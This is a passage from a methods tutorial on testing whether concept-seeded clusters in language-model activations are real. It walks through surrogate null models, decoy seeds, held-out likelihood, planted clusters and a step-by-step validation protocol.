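Surrogate data are artificial data drawn from a null model, which describes how the activations would be distributed if they had no clusters. The simplest reasonable null model is a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The researcher draws B surrogate datasets, each the same size as the real one, runs her whole analysis on each from the same seeds, and records the scores. If r of the surrogate scores are at least as good as the real score, the p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1), as in the earlier comparison with random networks.

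Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive this formula in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* and explain why the more obvious r/B is wrong. If the null model is true, the real score is one of B + 1 draws from the same distribution and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that r or fewer surrogates match or beat it is therefore (r + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 surrogates and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher who used r/B would reject the null model whenever r was 0 or 1, which happens by chance 9.5% of the time.

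The formula is exact only if the surrogates follow the true null distribution, but the researcher has to estimate that distribution's mean and covariance, which introduces error. If the data are Gaussian, she can avoid this error by adjusting each surrogate dataset so that its mean and covariance exactly match those of the real data. This works only if she has more activations than dimensions and built the seeds from other texts.

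"The whole analysis" includes every step that depends on the seeds. If she clusters only the activations that resemble her seeds, she must filter the surrogates the same way, because Balanov and colleagues showed that selecting noise that resembles a template is enough to reproduce the template.

She also needs a better score than seed alignment, which can be high on noise and low for a real cluster some distance from the seed. For two seeds of equal length, a better score after one pass is the distance between the two centroids along the line joining the seeds, divided by the standard deviation of the activations along that line. A single Gaussian scores 1.60 whatever its covariance. Two equal clusters on that line score 1.90 if their centres are six within-cluster standard deviations apart and 1.65 if they are two apart. If they are only 0.6 apart, the score exceeds the Gaussian value by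 less than 0.1%.

Neuroscientists use surrogates of this kind for recordings of many neurons. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* uses them to study rotating patterns of activity, which can appear by chance in a large and complex dataset. It tests whether the rotation is stronger in the recordings than in surrogates with matching means and correlations.

Beating these surrogates rules out unequal variance as the explanation, but few others. Activations could differ from a single Gaussian because they have long tails, lie along a curve, or bunch together by token. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* similarly warns that, in studies of nerve impulse timing, a simple null model yields more significant patterns for less effort, but the data may depart from it for reasons unrelated to the pattern. A stricter surrogate would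 also match the activations' distances from the mean, so that its tails were equally long.

Some null models are too easy to reject. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes one that shuffles each coordinate separately across the data points. This keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the correlations between coordinates, so a cloud stretched along a diagonal becomes round. Real activations would then differ from the shuffled data even if they formed a single cloud.

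Different claims need null models that destroy different structure, so *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses two. To test whether a classifier can predict a label from a model's activations, it shuffles the labels and leaves the activations unchanged. To test whether eight experimental conditions share coding directions, it reorders the coordinates separately within each condition, which keeps the values but breaks any direction the conditions share.

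### Decoy seeds

Surrogates replace the data and keep the seeds. To test the seeds instead, the researcher clusters her real activations again, starting from decoy vectors that don't represent any concept. If the decoys score as well as "anger", "fear" and "joy", her result doesn't depend on the concepts.

The decoys must have the same cosines with one another as the real seeds do, because perpendicular seeds give higher alignment than similar ones. The activations should also have the same variance along each decoy as along the real seed it replaces, because a seed along a high-variance direction produces a longer centroid. To meet both conditions, the researcher writes each real seed in coordinates along the principal axes of the activations, picks some axes at random, and flips the sign of those coordinates in every seed.

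For example, suppose the variances along three axes are 9, 4 and 1, and the seeds are (2, 1, 2) for anger and (1, 2, −2) for fear. Flipping the second axis gives the decoys (2, −1, 2) and (1, −2, −2). The flip keeps the seeds' lengths and leaves them perpendicular. The variance is 4.89 along both the anger seed and its decoy, and 3.22 along both the fear seed and its decoy. If the activations are a single Gaussian cloud, flipping an axis does not change their distribution, so real and decoy seeds have the same distribution of scores and the p-value formula applies to decoys as well.

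In three dimensions, the anger decoy still has a cosine of 0.78 with the anger seed. For a seed spread evenly over a thousand axes, the cosine would typically be about 0.03. But if a concept direction lies mostly along one or two wide axes, its decoys will closely resemble it or its opposite, and the comparison will have little power. The researcher should therefore report the cosines between the decoys and their seeds.

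Random directions without any matching are a much weaker control. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removed the part of each activation along a concept direction and measured how much this reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, the separation fell by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Henry notes that the random figure is what chance gives in a space with that many dimensions, and so does not treat the ratio of the two figures as an effect size.

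An apparent anomaly can shrink when the random control is matched to real activations. In GPT-2, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. This had looked like a defect of SAEs. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the comparison with random directions that followed the covariance of real activations. The effect of these directions was generally closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same.

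*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations of the activations as a null model that takes little compute. For seeded clustering, rotating the activations while leaving the seeds in place is equivalent to rotating the seeds. This preserves the cosines between seeds and leaves every cluster in the data intact, but it doesn't preserve the variance along the seeds, so sign flips give a fairer comparison.

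A researcher can also make decoys from text. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested image classifiers with random strings and terms from the Wikipedia page on Roman law in place of relevant concepts. In one of the vision-language models tested, random strings and relevant concepts both produced high activations. For emotion seeds, the researcher could apply the same recipe to stories about irrelevant subjects, or to the original stories with their labels shuffled. Unlike sign flips, these decoys reproduce any bias in the recipe.

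Clustering from decoy seeds can also recover real clusters. If the activations fall into a few tight groups, most seeds will lead to them, and the concept seeds may do no better than the decoys. That would be evidence against a special role for anger, but not against the existence of clusters.

### Held-out likelihood

Splitting any cloud of activations into clusters reduces squared error, but it doesn't always improve likelihood on new data. The log-likelihood of a new activation is the logarithm of the probability density that a fitted model assigns to it. If the activations come from one Gaussian, no other distribution can have a higher average log-likelihood on new data than that Gaussian. For example, replacing a one-dimensional Gaussian with two narrower ones, one centred on each half, lowers the held-out log-likelihood by about 0.045 per point.

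The researcher holds out whole texts, since tokens from the same text are not independent. She uses the remaining texts to fit a single Gaussian, a mixture that starts from her concept seeds, and several mixtures that start from decoys, with the same number of passes for each. She then compares their average log-likelihoods on the held-out texts.

A mixture can beat a single Gaussian without finding real clusters, because mixtures also fit long tails better. Suppose 90% of activations have variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions and 10% have variance 9, all around the same centre. These activations have no separate groups, yet a mixture that allows each cloud its own variance gains about 18 nats of log-likelihood per activation over a single Gaussian. With two real clusters whose centres are six standard deviations apart, the gain would be only about 0.46. Giving all the clouds the same covariance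 reduces this problem, but clouds far from the centre can still fit the tails. Decoy-seeded mixtures benefit from long tails too, so beating them is better evidence that the concept seeds have found something.

Fu and Perry found a related weakness in a popular method that fits Gaussian mixtures and picks the number of clusters by likelihood, with a penalty for extra parameters. The method did badly in their simulations when the groups had very different variances. It also returned five clusters in breast cancer data where researchers recognise two or three.

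This control can miss weak clusters in many dimensions, because errors in the estimated centres lower a mixture's score. With 100,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the errors in 12 centres lower the score by roughly 0.25 per activation, more than half of the gain from the two well-separated clusters. Projecting the activations onto a few dozen principal axes makes this reduction smaller but may discard the cluster. The researcher should compute these axes from the training texts.

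### Assigning on some coordinates and averaging the rest

Data thinning adds noise so that the values used to assign a point to a cluster are independent of the values used to compute the cluster's average. Another way to separate assignment from averaging is to use different coordinates for each.

Fu and Perry use this idea to choose the number of clusters. They cluster the training points on one set of coordinates and train a classifier to predict each point's cluster from the remaining coordinates. They then apply the classifier to test points and measure the squared distance, in the first set of coordinates, between each point and the centre of its predicted cluster. On a single cloud of uncorrelated Gaussian data, the remaining coordinates contain no information about the first set, so extra clusters make the predictions worse.

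Correlation breaks the method. Suppose X and Y both have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ, and k-means cuts Y into two clusters with centres at ±0.80. The sign of X predicts the cluster. Compared with always predicting zero, the mean squared error changes by

0.64 × (1 − 2ρ)

which is negative when ρ is above 1/2. The method then finds two clusters or more in a single cloud, and simulations with 20,000 points confirmed this threshold.

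Their remedy is to whiten the data, stretching and squeezing it until the noise has variance 1 in every direction, and then rotate it at random so that each cluster's centre is spread over all the coordinates. They don't prove that this works, but both versions of the method found acceptable numbers of clusters in three real datasets, which none of the eight competing methods did. In the voting records of 232 members of Congress from two parties, for example, the gap statistic found eight clusters and their method found two.

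To adapt this to seeds, a researcher can whiten the activations, apply the same transformation to the seeds, and rotate both. She then assigns each activation to a seed using half of the coordinates, averages the other half within each cluster, and compares that average with the seed's values in those coordinates. With 10,000 points of noise in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, as with data thinning. Long tails alone don't spoil the test, because the withheld coordinates still average to zero if whitening makes the cloud symmetric in every direction, but a curved cloud could.

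As with thinning, she has to choose which covariance to use. Fu and Perry estimate the covariance within clusters from a preliminary k-means fit. If k-means has split a single cloud, the remaining correlation could make the withheld average follow the seed. The covariance of the whole dataset is safer but removes much of the signal. With it, by a rough calculation, two equal clusters six standard deviations apart would move each withheld average by only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 if she knew the true covariance within clusters. With 10,000 activations she could still detect a shift of 0.10, because its standard error would be about 0.014. A rare cluster loses less of its signal because it adds little to the total variance.

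### Labels from the text alone

None of the controls so far tests whether the "anger" cluster is related to anger. To test this, the researcher can have people, or a separate language model that sees only the text, label which passages express anger. She then checks whether cluster membership predicts these labels on new texts.

An anger seed is already a classifier, though. If she built it from angry and calm stories, activations that lie along it will tend to come from angry texts, even if they form a continuous cloud. The cluster's accuracy then comes from its seed. She should therefore compare how well the centroid and the seed predict the labels. If the centroid does no better, clustering has added nothing that this test can detect. A simple list of angry words is another useful baseline, since the cluster may just be activations on the token "angry".

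Shuffled labels give a baseline for chance, but that baseline depends on how the labels are shuffled. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) used vectors from BERT to predict properties of words. As a control, it gave each word as many properties as it really had, but chose them at random. A classifier could still predict these to some degree, and did better than on a completely random table of numbers. If that table had been the only baseline, the meaningless properties would have appeared to be present in BERT. For anger labels, the shuffle should keep the number of angry texts the same and reassign labels by whole text, so that all tokens from one text share a label.

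The test must use different texts from those used to compute the seeds. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) compared concept directions with classifier weights and noted that using the same word pairs for both could inflate their agreement. It repeated the comparison with held-out pairs and with shuffled labels, and concluded that the agreement was real.

### Planted clusters

If her result fails these tests, the researcher needs to know whether the tests could have detected a real cluster. To find out, she can plant a cluster in surrogate data by adding a fixed vector to some of the points, then run the full analysis, repeating this for vectors of different lengths. The shortest vector that she detects in, say, 80% of runs is her detection limit.

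The table gives a rough calculation for the distance score from the section on surrogate data. It uses 10,000 activations, two planted clusters of equal size, seeds that lie exactly along the line between the clusters, and a test at the 5% level. Distances are in within-cluster standard deviations.

| Distance between planted centres | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 44% |
| 1.2 | 87% |
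| 1.4 | over 99% |

Real seeds will not point exactly at the clusters. If the line between the seeds has a cosine of 0.5 with the line between the clusters, cluster centres that are 1.2 apart are only 0.6 apart along the seed line, and the chance of detecting them falls from 87% to 8%. The researcher should therefore plant clusters at an angle to her seeds.

She should also plant them at a realistic size. Most concepts are rare, and a rare cluster can lower the distance score instead of raising it. If 1% of activations lie five standard deviations from the rest, the score is about 1.5, which is below the 1.60 of a single Gaussian. A test that looks for high values would miss this cluster however many activations she collected. Held-out likelihood would be a better test for it.

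Fu and Perry tested their own method this way. They planted two equal clusters in 20,000 points and counted how many times in ten runs the method preferred two clusters to one. The results matched their theory. By their formula, if the clusters are equally far apart along both coordinates and that distance is less than 1.75 standard deviations, the method would miss them even with unlimited data. It can therefore report one cluster when there are two.

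### Steering along the centroid

Steering a model along a centroid can show that the direction has an effect, but not that a cluster exists. Suppose the later layers compute the inner product w·h from an activation h, and the model writes more angrily when this product is large. Adding a vector v to h raises the product by w·v, whether the other activations form tight groups or one smooth cloud.

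A centroid's steering effect can also come from its seed. If the anger direction steers the model well, a centroid with a cosine of 0.96 to that direction should steer it nearly as well when scaled to the same length, even if the researcher computed the centroid from pure noise.

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of locating concepts with many members, such as animals and countries, in four language models. They moved activations towards points sampled from each method's representation of a concept and checked what the models wrote. Flat regions passing through the concept's average activation steered the models more reliably than single directions or flat regions through zero, and much of the advantage came from the average. Any set of texts has an average activation, even if the activations don't gather around it.

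### A protocol for seeded clustering

Testing many layers and seeds makes false positives likely. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 random shuffles. With r/B, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and those would survive any correction for multiple testing. A researcher who tests 12 seeds in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2-2B-it runs 312 tests. If she uses r/B with 100 surrogates per test, she should expect about three p-values of zero from data without clusters. If she uses the correct formula and divides the 5% threshold by 312, she needs at least 6,239 surrogates per test before any result can be significant.

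Another correction takes less compute and tests only the highest score. She first puts all 312 scores on a common scale. For instance, she can subtract the surrogate mean for that layer and seed and divide by the surrogate standard deviation. She then compares the highest real score with the highest score in each surrogate run, which gives one p-value for the whole search. With 99 surrogate runs, that p-value can be as low as 0.01. Each run must cover every layer and seed she tried, including those she would not have reported.

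The steps in order are:

1. Build the seeds from separate texts. Choose the layers, the number of passes and the score before clustering, and set aside whole texts for testing.
2. Plant weak clusters in surrogate data to find out what the analysis can detect. If it misses clusters of a plausible size, collect more activations or change the score.
3. Cluster the real activations. Report the seed alignment and the length of each centroid as descriptions, without treating them as evidence.
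4. Repeat the analysis on surrogate data, and correct for all layers and seeds with the highest score. If the real result does not stand out, stop and report the smallest cluster that step 2 could detect.
5. Repeat it on the real activations with decoy seeds. If the decoys do as well, the activations may have structure, but the result gives no reason to connect it with the concepts.
6. Check the surviving clusters on the held-out texts, using likelihood and withheld coordinates. A cluster that passes only the likelihood test may reflect long tails.
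7. Compare the clusters with labels from the text, and with the predictions of the seeds and of a word list. If the labels don't match, drop the concept's name.
8. Steer the model only to test whether it uses the direction, and include the original seed and matched decoys in the comparison.
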